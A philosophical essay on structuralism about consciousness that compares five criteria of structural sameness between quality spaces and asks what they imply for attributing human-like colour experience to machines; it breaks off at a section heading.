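# When Do Two Experiences Have the Same Structure? Five Criteria of Sameness and What They Imply for Machines

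## What it means for two experiences to share a structure

Structuralism about consciousness is the view that an experience's relations to other experiences fix what it is like. For example, seeing red is more like seeing orange than like seeing green. Structuralists hold that what it is like to see red consists entirely in how similar it is to seeing each of the other colours, whereas most people would assume that each experience has a nature of its own. If structuralists are right, two people have the same experience when their experiences occupy the same place in the same structure, and the same would be true of a person and a machine. The consequences of the view therefore depend on what counts as the same structure. Two sets of colour experiences might match in every distance between colours, only in which pairs are closer than which, or only in how the colours connect to one another.

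Philosophers call what it is like to have an experience its phenomenal character. A quality space is a set of experienced qualities, such as colours, ordered by how similar they are to one another. Psychologists build quality spaces from people's judgments. According to Fleming and Shea's *Quality space computations for consciousness* (2024), people usually rate how similar two stimuli are, pick the odd one out of three, or arrange pictures so that similar ones lie close together. A statistical procedure called multidimensional scaling then searches for an arrangement of points in few dimensions whose distances fit the answers. Colours need three dimensions: hue, saturation and lightness. The structure of this space differs from that of the light that reaches the eye. The philosopher Holger Lyre notes in *Neurophenomenal structuralism* (2022) that the visible spectrum runs along a line from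 violet to red, while the hues people experience form a circle, with purples between violet and red that no single wavelength produces.

One can accept every published colour space and still reject structuralism. An intrinsicalist holds that red has a nature of its own, which would be the same if there were no other colours, and that red is similar to orange because of the natures of the two. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, oppose this view by citing the philosopher Austen Clark, for whom orange is at best something like a reddish yellow, as similar to red as to yellow, complementary to turquoise, and so on, with no further nature beyond such relations. Lyre's main argument is that strictly intrinsic, unrelated qualities would leave colour similarities unexplained. The argument has some force but does not settle the matter, as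 Lyre grants. Two stones have a definite ratio of weights because each has its own weight, and an intrinsicalist can likewise say that red and orange are similar because each has its own nature. Lyre also mentions a finding stressed by the philosopher David Papineau, that people can tell apart millions of colours side by side but can identify far fewer one at a time. This fits structuralism well, though poor memory for shades would also explain it.

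Structuralism comes in several strengths. Lee and Fink, in *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, separate methodological structuralists, who think that scientific methods give knowledge only of the structural features of consciousness, from ontic structuralists, who think that consciousness is nothing more than structure. Fleming and Shea distinguish two hypotheses about how we experience similarity. On the modest one, a person experiences similarities only between things that are present in the experience, such as a red patch beside an orange one. On the stronger one, each experience of a colour places it within the whole range of possible colours, much as the dot on a phone's map shows where the user is relative to everything else on the screen. A creature that could only ever see one flash of light would then not see it as having any particular colour. Structuralism fits best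 with the stronger hypothesis, and Fink and colleagues accept the holism this implies. On their view, people with red–green colour blindness differ from other people in all their colour experiences, including blue, because their whole colour space has a different shape.

"Structure" can also mean the relations among the parts of a single experience. In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) distinguish models of this kind of structure from models of the relations between experiences. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), a work in the tradition of integrated information theory, models the structure within a single experience. It starts with an experience such as seeing a printed sentence, where words sit side by side and letters are made of smaller marks, and looks for causal relations in a physical system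 that match the relations among those parts. Lyre counts integrated information theory as the opposite of structuralism, because on that theory the character of an experience does not depend on other experiences at all. What follows is about relations between experiences.

### Having an experience, and what it is like

Structuralism is a theory of what experiences are like, not of which systems have them. Lyre makes this explicit by calling it a theory of specific rather than generic consciousness. On Lyre's account, seeing red requires both a state with the right location among all possible colour experiences and some general mechanism that makes the state conscious. Lyre leaves the mechanism open. It might be global broadcast of information through the brain, as in workspace theories, or the brain's representation of its own states, as in higher-order theories.

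A shared structure is not enough to show that a system has experiences. A text file listing the coordinates of a colour space can reproduce the distances between colours to any precision, but nobody infers that the file sees anything. If a system's internal states match the structure of human colour experience, a structuralist may therefore conclude only that any colour experiences it has are like human ones. If they don't match, the structuralist may conclude that whatever the system experiences, if anything, differs from what people experience.

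Fleming and Shea argue that some accounts of why a state is conscious are harder than others to combine with a given account of its character, although researchers commonly assume that any two will combine. Some workspace and higher-order theories require the brain to re-represent a sensory content elsewhere before it becomes conscious. On these theories, if the whole colour space shapes each colour experience, the brain would have to reproduce the whole space there too. Evidence about character can therefore count for or against a theory of which states are conscious, but it does not justify inferring consciousness from structure alone.

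### Structure and isomorphism

Fink and colleagues define a structure as a set of items (the domain) together with relations among them. Three people ordered by age form a structure, and so do three stones ordered by weight. An isomorphism between two structures is a mapping that pairs their items one to one, with none left over, so that a relation holds among items of one exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the other. Pairing the oldest person with the heaviest stone, the next oldest with the next heaviest, and the youngest with the lightest gives an isomorphism. Psychologists call this kind of likeness between relations, without likeness between the items themselves, second-order similarity.

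Isomorphic structures are structurally indistinguishable, so an ontic structuralist has to say that isomorphic sets of experiences are alike in character. However, Kleiner points out in *Three Comments in Case of a Structural Turn in Consciousness Science* that many structures have automorphisms, mappings onto themselves that exchange items while keeping every relation, so the structure alone can't distinguish the exchanged items. The relations also have to be of a definite kind, such as similarity in experience. Otherwise, any collection with enough members has the structure, as the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell in 1928.

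The natural way to record similarity is a dissimilarity matrix, a table that shows how different the items in each pair are. The table is symmetric and has zeros down the diagonal, so $n$ items yield $n(n-1)/2$ numbers, which is six for four items and 28 for eight. Researchers can make one table from a person's similarity ratings, another from brain recordings and a third from the activity of an artificial network, then compare them even though the raw data are of different kinds.

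How closely two such tables must agree to be isomorphic depends on which relations one lists. If the list contains the relation "$x$ and $y$ lie $r$ units apart" for every number $r$, an isomorphism must preserve every distance. If it contains only "$x$ and $y$ are closer than $z$ and $w$", an isomorphism must preserve the order of the distances but may change all their sizes, even though the items and measurements are the same as before. A structuralist who holds that isomorphic experiences are alike therefore needs to specify the relations to settle which experiences are alike.

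### What neurophenomenal structuralists ask of the brain

Fink, Kob and Lyre propose the most developed version of the view, neurophenomenal structuralism. It holds that an experience's place in a quality space fully individuates it, and that structure in the brain mirrors the structure of that space. They treat this mainly as a method for finding the neural basis of experience. For example, many brain areas respond to colour, but if mirroring is required, an area whose responses do not share the structure of colour experience merely correlates with it. Lyre extends the view in a later paper, where he also defends the metaphysical claim about individuation.

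Fink and colleagues apply their account to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger, who recorded activity in several visual areas while people looked at eight colours. The colours were equally light and evenly spaced around a ring centred on grey in a standard colour space. When the activity patterns were reduced to two dimensions, the eight clusters of responses in area V4 formed a closed loop that did not cross itself, in the order of the colour circle. The clusters in V1, an earlier stage of vision, did not form such a loop, even though a decoder could identify the colour a person was seeing more accurately from V1 activity than from V4 activity. The motion area MT+ showed only random patterns. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate for the neural basis of colour experience and that V1 is probably a mere correlate.

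On the nearest reading of their text, Fink and colleagues require neural states to preserve the order of similarities between experiences, though they do not commit themselves to this. They describe their constraint as comparative. If one experience is grouped more closely with a second than with a third, they write, the corresponding neural states must preserve this grouping "in some respect". V4 certainly does not reproduce the distances in the colour space exactly, since they say it does not capture that space perfectly. They decline to say whether the structure of experience is metrical, that is, whether it includes definite distances at all. Elsewhere they treat closeness in neural activity as an indicator of degrees of similarity, which suggests something metrical, and in a footnote they mention a comparable proposal by the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes on which the mapping need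 only preserve topology.

Their official mathematics leaves the question just as open. They ask for a surjective homomorphism from neural states to experiences, but don't specify which relations it has to preserve. A homomorphism is a mapping under which, whenever a relation holds among some items, the corresponding relation holds among their images. "Surjective" means that every experience is the image of at least one neural state. They choose this over an isomorphism because many neural states can give rise to the same experience. For example, colours can look the same after some neurons die.

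The implication also runs in the wrong direction, from neural relations to relations among experiences. A set of neural states with no relations among them would satisfy it, because there would be nothing to carry over. Fink and colleagues explain that they want every relation among experiences to have a neural counterpart, which is the converse. Replacing the one-way implication with "exactly when" would fix this, and their definition of an isomorphism as a one-to-one homomorphism needs the same fix. Kleiner raises a related difficulty. Much of what happens in a brain has nothing to do with experience, so a mapping from the brain to experience has to skip many neural states and ignore many neural relations. Once both omissions are allowed, such a mapping always exists and the claim is empty. Kleiner would prefer an isomorphism from the quality space onto some part of the physical structure.

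A many-to-one mapping also cannot preserve distances as it stands. If two different neural states give rise to the same shade of red, the mapping reduces the distance between them to zero. The remedy is to treat all the neural states that go with one experience as a single item, as Brouwer and Heeger in effect did when they grouped the responses to each colour into a cluster. There are then as many neural items as experiences, and one can ask how well the relations among the neural items match those among the experiences. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, argue that even a perfect match would not be enough to fix content, because the computations surrounding a set of neural states determine what the dimensions of their space stand for.

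### A criterion as a set of allowed transformations

Mathematicians faced a similar question in the nineteenth century, when geometry had split into several subjects with different standards for which figures count as the same. Felix Klein answered it in 1872 in a programme he wrote on joining the University of Erlangen, available in English as *A comparative review of recent researches in geometry* (2008). The mathematician Richard Courant, in remarks reproduced in *Klein vs Mehrtens* (2018), summed up Klein's idea: each geometry studies what stays unchanged under a given group of transformations. A geometry that allows more transformations can therefore distinguish fewer figures. Euclidean geometry allows figures to be moved and turned, which preserves lengths and angles. Topology allows any continuous deformation that can be continuously undone, which preserves neither lengths nor angles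 but does preserve properties such as whether a curve is closed.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens applied the same idea to measurement in the 1940s. Inches and centimetres record the same lengths equally well, and *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes how Stevens classified scales by the transformations that turn one legitimate record into another. In the definitions of Narens (1981), a ratio scale allows multiplication by a positive number, an interval scale also allows the addition of a constant, and an ordinal scale allows any transformation that preserves order. When people rate how different two experiences are, the type of scale determines what we can infer from their ratings. If a person rates one pair of colours 2 and another pair 4, the numbers may mean that the second pair is twice as different, or only that it is more different.

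A criterion of sameness specifies which transformations leave a structure the same. Computer scientists use such criteria to compare neural networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, a representation is a table of numbers, with one row for each input and one column for each artificial neuron. Two representations are equivalent relative to a group of transformations if some member of the group turns one into the other. A group, in the mathematical sense, must include the transformation that changes nothing, the reverse of each of its members, and the result of performing any two in succession. These conditions ensure that every representation is equivalent to itself, that if one is equivalent to another, the reverse also holds, and that two representations equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other.

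### Five criteria and four points

Four points in a plane are enough to show how the criteria differ. (Three would be too few, because an invertible linear map plus a shift can turn any triangle into any other.) Let four shades have the positions $A(0,0)$, $B(1,0)$, $C(0,2)$ and $D(3,3)$ in one person's quality space, and consider four altered copies. The first is the original rotated by a right angle. The second is three times as large. The third is stretched fourfold along the first axis, as if differences of one kind, say in hue, counted four times as much; this puts $B$ at $(4,0)$ and $D$ at $(12,3)$. In the fourth, only $D$ moves, to $(4,4)$. The table gives all six distances, ordered from the closest pair in the original to the most distant.

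| Pair | Original | Rotated | Three times as large | Stretched fourfold | $D$ moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| AC | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| BC | 2.24 | 2.24 | 6.71 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| CD | 3.16 | 3.16 | 9.49 | 12.04 | 4.47 |
| BD | 3.61 | 3.61 | 10.82 | 8.54 | 5.00 |
| AD | 4.24 | 4.24 | 12.73 | 12.37 | 5.66 |
| Same as the original under | – | all five criteria | all but isometry | linear and topological | rank-order and topological |

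Write $d_X$ for the distances in one structure and $d_Y$ for those in the other, and let $\varphi$ be a mapping that pairs off the items of $X$ and $Y$ one to one. The strictest criterion requires an isometry, a mapping that keeps every distance exactly:

$$d_Y(\varphi(x),\varphi(y)) = d_X(x,y) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

Only the rotated copy passes. Rotation changes its coordinates but not its column in the table, because a dissimilarity matrix does not depend on how the axes are oriented.

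Under the scale criterion, two structures are the same when there is one positive number $r$ such that

$$d_Y(\varphi(x),\varphi(y)) = r\, d_X(x,y) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

This lets in the enlarged copy, with $r = 3$. Ratios survive (AC is still twice AB) and absolute sizes do not.

The linear criterion works on positions. Suppose each item $i$ has coordinates $x_i$ in one space and $y_i$ in the other. The structures are linearly the same when a single invertible matrix $M$ and a single shift $b$ give

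$$y_i = M x_i + b \quad \text{for every item } i.$$

The stretched copy passes, since $M$ can multiply the first coordinate by four. The copy with $D$ moved fails. In the original, $D = -3.5A + 3B + 1.5C$, with weights that add up to one, and a linear map with a shift preserves such weights. With $D$ at $(4,4)$, the weights are $-5$, $4$ and $2$, so no choice of $M$ and $b$ maps the original to this copy. The criterion preserves straight lines and midpoints, but distances and angles can change almost arbitrarily.

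For rank-order sameness the pairs must fall in the same order from most to least similar:

$$d_X(x,y) \le d_X(z,w) \iff d_Y(\varphi(x),\varphi(y)) \le d_Y(\varphi(z),\varphi(w)).$$

Dovgoshey and Petrov (2012), in *Weak similarities of metric and semimetric spaces*, study mappings of this kind, which they call weak similarities. They define them differently, by a strictly increasing function that converts the distances of one space into those of the other, and *Ordinal spaces* (2024) contains a proof that such mappings are exactly the isomorphisms of the order relation between pairs. The copy with $D$ moved meets this criterion because the column still increases from top to bottom, even though three of the distances have grown. The stretched copy fails because AB and AC have exchanged ranks, and so have BD and CD.

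That last verdict depends on pairing $A$ with $A$, $B$ with $B$ and so on. The pairing is natural when the letters stand for stimuli, as when two people look at the same four patches of paint. A strict structuralist cannot assume it, because on that view an experience has no identity apart from its relations, and "the same structure" can only mean that some pairing works. If any pairing is allowed, the stretched copy passes after all, because pairing $B$ with $C$ and $C$ with $B$ cancels both exchanges of rank. Changing the stretch along the first axis to a factor of 1.5 avoids this problem. The order becomes AB, AC, BC, BD, CD, AD, with a single exchange, and no pairing restores the original order. Re-pairing also fails to make the copy with $D$ moved linearly the same as the original. Experimenters nearly always use the pairing that the stimuli supply, so they test for more than sameness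 of structure in the structuralist's sense.

The topological criterion requires only that $\varphi$ be continuous and have a continuous inverse. Any four separate points are topologically the same as any other four, because no point has others arbitrarily close to it and so every map between them is continuous. The criterion does distinguish some continuous spaces. The line of spectral wavelengths differs topologically from the circle of hues, because removing a point from the middle of a line leaves two pieces, while removing one from a circle leaves one. But experiments produce finite sets of points. Brouwer and Heeger's eight clusters in V4 are topologically the same as the eight in V1, and they form a loop only once someone has joined neighbouring hues with lines.

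The copy with $D$ moved also shows how much the choice of criterion matters for a holist. The distances among $A$, $B$ and $C$ are unchanged. But the structure has changed by the isometry criterion, so a holist who uses it must say that all four experiences have changed in character. By the rank-order criterion, all four are the same as before.

### How the criteria nest

An isometry is a change of scale with $r = 1$, so whatever meets the isometry criterion also meets the scale criterion. Multiplying all distances by one positive number keeps their order and preserves continuity, so sameness up to scale implies both rank-order and topological sameness. It also implies linear sameness if the items are points in a Euclidean space, because distances there fix a set of points up to rotation, reflection and shift, and these, like uniform enlargement, are special cases of an invertible linear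 map with a shift. In such a space, isometry therefore implies all the other criteria. Klabunde and colleagues arrange the groups of transformations in the same hierarchy. The Euclidean condition matters because a table of human similarity ratings may not fit any arrangement of points exactly, and the linear criterion cannot be applied without coordinates.

The criteria weaker than the scale criterion cannot all be ranked by strictness. The stretched copy is linearly the same as the original but differs in rank order, either with the letters paired as given or, if the stretch is 1.5, under any pairing. The copy with $D$ moved has the same rank order as the original but is not linearly the same. So on finite sets neither criterion implies the other, and a study that reports agreement under one has not shown agreement under the other. Linear sameness does imply topological sameness, since invertible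 linear maps are continuous in both directions.

For finite sets, the topological criterion requires only equal numbers of items, so anything that passes the rank-order criterion also passes the topological one. Dovgoshey and Petrov show that this can fail for infinite sets. A simple case of their construction has points $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, with $x_n$ at distance $1/n$ from $x_0$ for $n \geq 1$, and any two of the others, $x_i$ and $x_j$ with $i<j$, at distance $1/i$ from each other. The points $x_n$ get arbitrarily close to $x_0$ as $n$ grows. Adding 1 to every distance between distinct points keeps the pairs in the same rank order, but every point is now at least 1 away from all the others, so the two spaces have different topologies.

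Rank order can be a much stricter criterion when the points form a continuum. Dovgoshey and Petrov prove that between geodesic spaces, where any two points are joined by a path as long as the distance between them, every mapping that preserves the order of distances also preserves their ratios. The rank-order and scale criteria therefore coincide for such spaces. In the four-point example, $D$ can move outwards without changing the order because there are gaps between the six distances. If the rest of the plane were included, the order of all the distances would determine everything except the overall scale.

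## Exact distances, or distances up to an overall scale

The isometry and scale criteria disagree only about overall size. Suppose every difference between colours in one person's experience is half the corresponding difference in another's. The two colour spaces then have different structures by the isometry criterion but the same structure by the scale criterion, with $r = 1/2$. The criterion a structuralist should accept depends on whether experience has a unit of difference, an amount that is the same in every mind. We can compare tables in different cities by carrying a metre rule between them, but nobody can carry a colour difference from one mind to another, so the unit would have to come from within each mind.

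### Just noticeable differences as a unit

The best candidate for such a unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can detect. Isaac (2013), in *Quantifying the subjective*, describes how Ernst Weber measured it for weight in the nineteenth century. Weber had people compare boxes that looked the same but differed slightly in weight. The smallest difference they noticed was a roughly constant fraction of the weight, about 1/30 when their forearms rested on a table and about 1/40 when they stood and could heft the boxes. Weber's collaborator Gustav Fechner is usually credited with also assuming that every just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation. If so, we can measure how different two sensations are by counting the steps between them. Isaac regards this assumption as a stipulation that no experiment could test.

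*Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities* (Rosenthal, 2025) builds a theory of experienced qualities on the same unit, the just noticeable difference. Two stimuli are just noticeably different for a person if the person can tell them apart but could not if they were physically any closer. Rosenthal argues that a person can tell two stimuli apart only if they produce different mental qualities, so a map of the stimuli a person can discriminate is also a map of that person's qualities. To map colour, one would start from any shade and take just noticeable steps in every direction in which the stimulus can vary, until it was no longer perceptible. The fewer steps between two qualities, the more similar they are, and Rosenthal holds that there is no other measure of similarity. The procedure is meant to explain what a quality space is, and would take far too long to carry out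 in a laboratory.

One natural definition of the distance between two qualities is the smallest number of just noticeable steps from one to the other. Distances are then whole numbers, and an isometry is a one-to-one mapping that preserves every count. This definition gives the strongest case for using exact distances, because the unit comes from the subject's own abilities and experimenters can look for it without relying on introspection, even in animals trained to respond to differences. The counts also matter to what a subject can do. For example, someone with a hundred steps between black and white can sort greys that someone with fifty cannot.

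Rosenthal grants, however, that people can discriminate more finely than they are aware of. Rosenthal cites experiments from the philosopher Diana Raffman in which people judged two slightly different colours to be identical, yet registered the difference in a matching task, and infers that conscious qualities have unconscious aspects. This is awkward for a theory of phenomenal character, because some of the steps in the count then make no difference to what the experience is like.

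### What a count of steps measures

Weber's results also make it unclear whether the count measures how different two sensations are or how precisely people can compare them. If Weber's law holds exactly, the number of just noticeable steps from a weight $a$ to a heavier weight $b$ is $\ln(b/a)/\ln(1+k)$, where $k$ is the fraction Weber measured. From 100 to 200 grams there are about 21 steps for a resting arm and 28 for a person who hefts the weights. If the count measures difference in experience, the two weights feel a third further apart to the person hefting them. It seems at least as natural to say that hefting lets people compare the same two sensations more precisely.

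Modern work on colour thresholds raises the same problem. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) showed eight people three objects at a time, two of them the same colour, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Each person did this about 12,000 times. The threshold was the colour difference at which people were right two-thirds of the time. Thresholds were smallest near the grey of the background and grew with distance from it. The data cannot show why, because a threshold depends on how much a change of colour alters an internal signal relative to how much that signal varies by chance. Away from grey, the signals for neighbouring colours may be closer together, or they may be noisier. Two people could therefore have the same thresholds even if one had both larger signals and more noise.

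The count also depends on a convention. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, point out that an experimenter has to choose how reliably people must detect a difference before it counts as noticeable, and that a lax enough standard makes the just noticeable difference as small as one likes. Comparisons between people still hold if experimenters apply one standard to everyone and people's accuracy improves in the same way as differences grow. Changing the standard then multiplies everyone's count by about the same factor, like a change from inches to centimetres.

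A more serious problem is that small colour differences do not seem to add up to large ones. *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (Stark, Turton and Bujack, 2025) tested 755 people online. In each trial, participants saw three colours from a single line through colour space and chose which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. On both lines tested, one from green to pink and the other from blue to orange, the models that best predicted the answers were ones in which a large difference looks smaller than the sum of the small differences it contains. A correction fitted to one line worked less well on the other, so the discrepancy depends on the colours' location in colour space as well as the distance between them. Large differences may also need separate treatment because they often cross the boundary between two colour categories, a possibility that *Increasing magnitude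 of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) investigates.

Rosenthal could reply that judgments about large differences are a poor guide. He writes that it is unclear what it would mean to ask whether red is more similar to turquoise than to forest green. That reply suits a theory that defines qualities by discrimination. But structuralists began from the fact that red is more like orange than like green, so they cannot easily dismiss similarity judgments that conflict with a count of steps.

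### Gromov–Wasserstein distance

If experience does have a unit, measured distances still never match perfectly, so researchers need to measure how far two structures are from being isometric. One such measure is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which the mathematician Facundo Mémoli introduced for comparing shapes. It suits structuralists because they don't have to decide in advance which item in one structure corresponds to which in the other.

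Give each item $x_i$ of a structure $X$ a weight $p_i$, and each item $y_j$ of $Y$ a weight $q_j$, so that each set of weights adds up to one. Experimenters usually weight all stimuli equally. A coupling $\pi$ is a table of numbers, none of them negative, in which $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that $x_i$ shares with $y_j$. Row $i$ of the table adds up to $p_i$ and column $j$ to $q_j$. Up to a constant factor that some authors include, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is

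$$GW(X,Y)=\min_{\pi}\left(\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\bigl|d_X(x_i,x_k)-d_Y(y_j,y_l)\bigr|^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The formula compares every pair in $X$ with every pair in $Y$, counts each mismatch in proportion to the weight that the coupling gives it, and uses the coupling with the smallest total. If an isometry matches the items of $X$ with items of $Y$ that have the same weights, the coupling that follows it leaves no mismatch, and the result is zero. Conversely, if every item has some weight, a result of zero means that such an isometry exists. So two sets of three colours with identical distances will have a positive Gromov–Wasserstein distance if one set gives half of its weight to red and the other spreads its weight evenly. The minimum is hard to find, and an algorithm may return a coupling that is not the best, so a reported value can be too high.

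If $Y$ is a copy of $X$ with every distance multiplied by $r$, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between them is $|1-r|$ times the root-mean-square distance in $X$. Take the four shades $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ from the table above, with equal weights. Their root-mean-square distance is about 2.52, counting each shade's zero distance from itself, so a copy at half the size is about 1.26 away from the original. The copy in which only $D$ moved is at most 0.84 away. By this measure, halving every distance changes the structure more than moving $D$ does, even though only moving $D$ changes the proportions. But if the distances in each structure are first divided by their root-mean-square value, the half-size copy is at distance zero from the original and the copy with $D$ moved is not. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance therefore tests for isometry when the distances are left as they are, and for sameness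 up to scale when they are rescaled this way. To interpret a study that uses it, such as one comparing the colour judgments of language models with those of people, a reader needs to know whether the researchers rescaled the distances first.

### Systems without noise

The just noticeable difference is hard to apply to machines. People have one because their responses to the same stimulus vary from trial to trial, so they sometimes miss a small difference. An artificial neural network is usually deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activity. If two inputs produce different activity, even in the last decimal place, a suitable readout could tell them apart every time. Such a network therefore has no just noticeable difference unless someone stipulates one.

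An engineer could stipulate a limit of discrimination by adding random noise to the activity, or by treating the rounding of numbers inside the computer as the limit. The number of steps between two colours would then depend on how much noise the engineer added or how many digits the computer stored. Language models usually choose their words at random from probabilities they compute, so one could instead measure how often a model answers that two colours differ. But that frequency depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If the count of steps fixed the structure, the same model would have a different colour space whenever a user changed the temperature.

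A deterministic network that has learned to answer "same" or "different" has a definite boundary between the two answers, but this boundary gives no information about the size of the differences between the network's states. It therefore cannot define the unit, even if we attribute discrimination to a whole system performing a task. Psychologists separate people's sensitivity from their willingness to answer "different", which changes with rewards and instructions. Without noise, sensitivity has no limit, so the network's boundary reflects only its willingness to answer "different", which depends on how training penalised the two kinds of mistake.

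The choice between exact distances and distances up to an overall scale affects what structuralists can conclude about machines. Suppose a deterministic network represents colours in exactly the same proportions as human experience. By the isometry criterion, with distances measured in just noticeable differences, the network either has no definite colour structure or has one with unlimited steps between any two colours. Either way, it doesn't match a human being. Adding the right amount of random noise could make it match, but it seems odd that a random number generator could give a machine human colour experience.

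### Why approximate sameness is not enough

People do not match one another exactly either. Rosenthal accepts that no two people discriminate equally well and that each person's ability varies over time, and infers that people differ slightly in the qualities they can experience. In a 1971 experiment reported by Isaac, Günter Wyszecki and G. H. Fielder asked three people to adjust a colour until it and two others were all equally different from one another. Allowing for each person's margin of error, different people agreed about half the time. A single person's settings also varied from day to day more than the researchers had expected.

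Such variation is a limited problem for Rosenthal's own theory, which identifies a quality by the stimulus it enables a person to distinguish from stimuli that are only just noticeably different. It is a much bigger problem for a holist, who believes that a change anywhere in the colour space alters every colour experience. Combined with the isometry criterion, holism implies that no two people have ever had the same colour experience, and that one person probably never has the same one on two different days.

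Relaxing the criterion to approximate isometry, for instance a Gromov–Wasserstein distance below some small number, creates a problem, because sameness of character has to be transitive and approximate sameness is not. If seeing red is exactly the same for Ann as for Ben, and exactly the same for Ben as for Carla, it is exactly the same for Ann as for Carla. Now suppose 51 people stand in a row. The first has 100 just noticeable steps between black and white, each of the others has one step fewer than the person before, and the last has 50. Neighbours differ by no more than 2 per cent. If so small a difference leaves the character of experience the same, then the first person's experience has the same character as the second's, the second's as the third's, and so on, so the first and last people have the same experience even though the last has half as many steps. Gromov–Wasserstein distances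 guarantee only that two structures each within $\varepsilon$ of a third lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other.

(Discrimination within one person is also not transitive, which is a separate problem. Someone may be unable to tell the first of three greys from the second, or the second from the third, and still tell the first from the third. Rosenthal deals with this by representing qualities as small overlapping regions instead of points.)

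A structuralist's best reply is to give up the idea that people normally share experiences exactly. Experiences in different minds would instead be more or less alike, as two shades of red are, and likeness does not have to be transitive. Structuralists can accept this, since intrinsicalists have no guarantee that two people's reds match exactly either. But their claims about a machine would then be about how close its structure is to a human one. They would also need a reason to count some mismatches as more important than others, which the claim that structure fixes character does not provide by itself. Structuralists need the same reply under the scale criterion, because real data will never match perfectly, even after rescaling. Allowing a change of scale does remove one source of mismatch, and the evidence suggests that it is a large one.

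### The case for ratios

Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, asked eight observers to adjust the colour of a disc until it looked notably different in quality from the ring around it. Such differences are about ten times as large as just noticeable ones. The observers did this for 35 reference colours spread through the range that a screen can show, in seven orientations each. Their maps of colour space were very similar apart from a single overall factor for each person. The researchers normalise for this factor, which may reflect only how large a difference each person counts as notable. Isaac describes a similar result from 1941, when W. D. Wright and three students measured equal-looking steps between colours. The students' steps differed from Wright's in size but had largely the same pattern. Wright's own steps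 were smaller in the first weeks than later, presumably because his standard had changed rather than his colour experience. Experiments of this kind measure the proportions of a colour space but not its overall size.

Fechner's mathematics leaves the size open as well. Dzhafarov and Colonius show that Fechner derived his law in two ways, neither of which uses just noticeable differences, and that he treated counting them only as an approximation. In the derivation that later psychologists forgot, he assumed that the dissimilarity $D(a,b)$ of two stimuli depends only on the ratio of their physical magnitudes, so that $D(a,b) = F(b/a)$ for some function $F$. He also assumed that dissimilarities add up, so that for $a \le b \le c$

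$$F(c/a) = F(b/a) + F(c/b).$$

The only well-behaved solution is $D(a,b) = K\log(b/a)$, where $K$ can be any positive number. Lights of intensity 10 and 1,000 are therefore twice as dissimilar as lights of intensity 10 and 100. The assumptions don't fix $K$, so they don't determine how dissimilar either pair is.

Blumson (2018), in *Distance and Dissimilarity*, discusses a much more general result of this kind. It starts from bare comparisons, such as that $a$ is at least as dissimilar to $b$ as $c$ is to $d$. People measure length by laying rods end to end, which is impossible with dissimilarities, but one thing can lie between two others. If venison lies between beef and kangaroo and is equally dissimilar to both, then beef is twice as dissimilar to kangaroo as it is to venison. Under certain conditions, comparisons like these determine every distance up to multiplication by a positive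 number. If $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are two ways of assigning distances that fit all the comparisons and add up along such paths, then

$$\gamma(a,b) = r\,\delta(a,b) \quad \text{for some } r > 0 \text{ and all } a, b.$$

Dissimilarity has a ratio scale, so the choice of unit is arbitrary. For a structuralist who thinks that all facts about similarity are comparative, nothing can fix $r$, and such a structuralist should adopt a criterion no stricter than the scale criterion.

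Blumson doubts that the conditions hold for things in general. Among actual things, there may be nothing at the required point between turkey and duck. Possible things can be too far apart, because no finite number of additional books turns a small library into an infinite one. Colours don't differ infinitely, but Stark and colleagues found that the shrinkage of large colour differences varies across colour space, so people's comparisons may not fit a scale on which distances add up. If the differences shrank by the same formula everywhere, the comparisons would still fit such a scale, because the formula would not change the order of the differences. The argument therefore gives a good reason to reject a unit of difference, but a weaker reason to believe that colour differences have definite ratios.

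Metaphysicians have a similar debate about mass, which *The squared mass-ratios puzzle for comparativism* (2025) sets out in Shamik Dasgupta's terms. Absolutists hold that facts such as an object's having a mass of 3 kilograms are basic and that the ratios between masses depend on them, while comparativists hold that the ratios are basic. Dasgupta defends comparativism by arguing that nobody could tell if every mass doubled, so absolute masses are redundant in physics. Absolutists reply that the doubling would have effects, because the Earth would pull back a rocket that would otherwise have escaped. This reply depends on comparing mass with the rocket's speed, which has not changed in proportion.

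A structuralist who insists on exact distances is an absolutist about differences between experiences, and one who adopts the scale criterion is a comparativist. Structuralism is consistent with either, since a difference between two experiences is a relation even if it has an absolute size. But the motive for structuralism favours comparativism. Someone who denies that red has any nature beyond its differences from other colours needs a special reason to say that those differences have sizes beyond their ratios to one another. For an absolutist about experience, noise can play the role of the rocket's speed, because people make more mistakes if colour differences halve and the noise stays the same. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone took this route in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927). He asked what the distance between two sensory qualities could consist in if neither quality is itself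 a magnitude, and answered by using the variability of people's responses to a stimulus as the unit. Whether that answer helps the structuralist depends on whether noise is part of what experience is like or only limits what people can do with it.

### Comparing networks of different sizes

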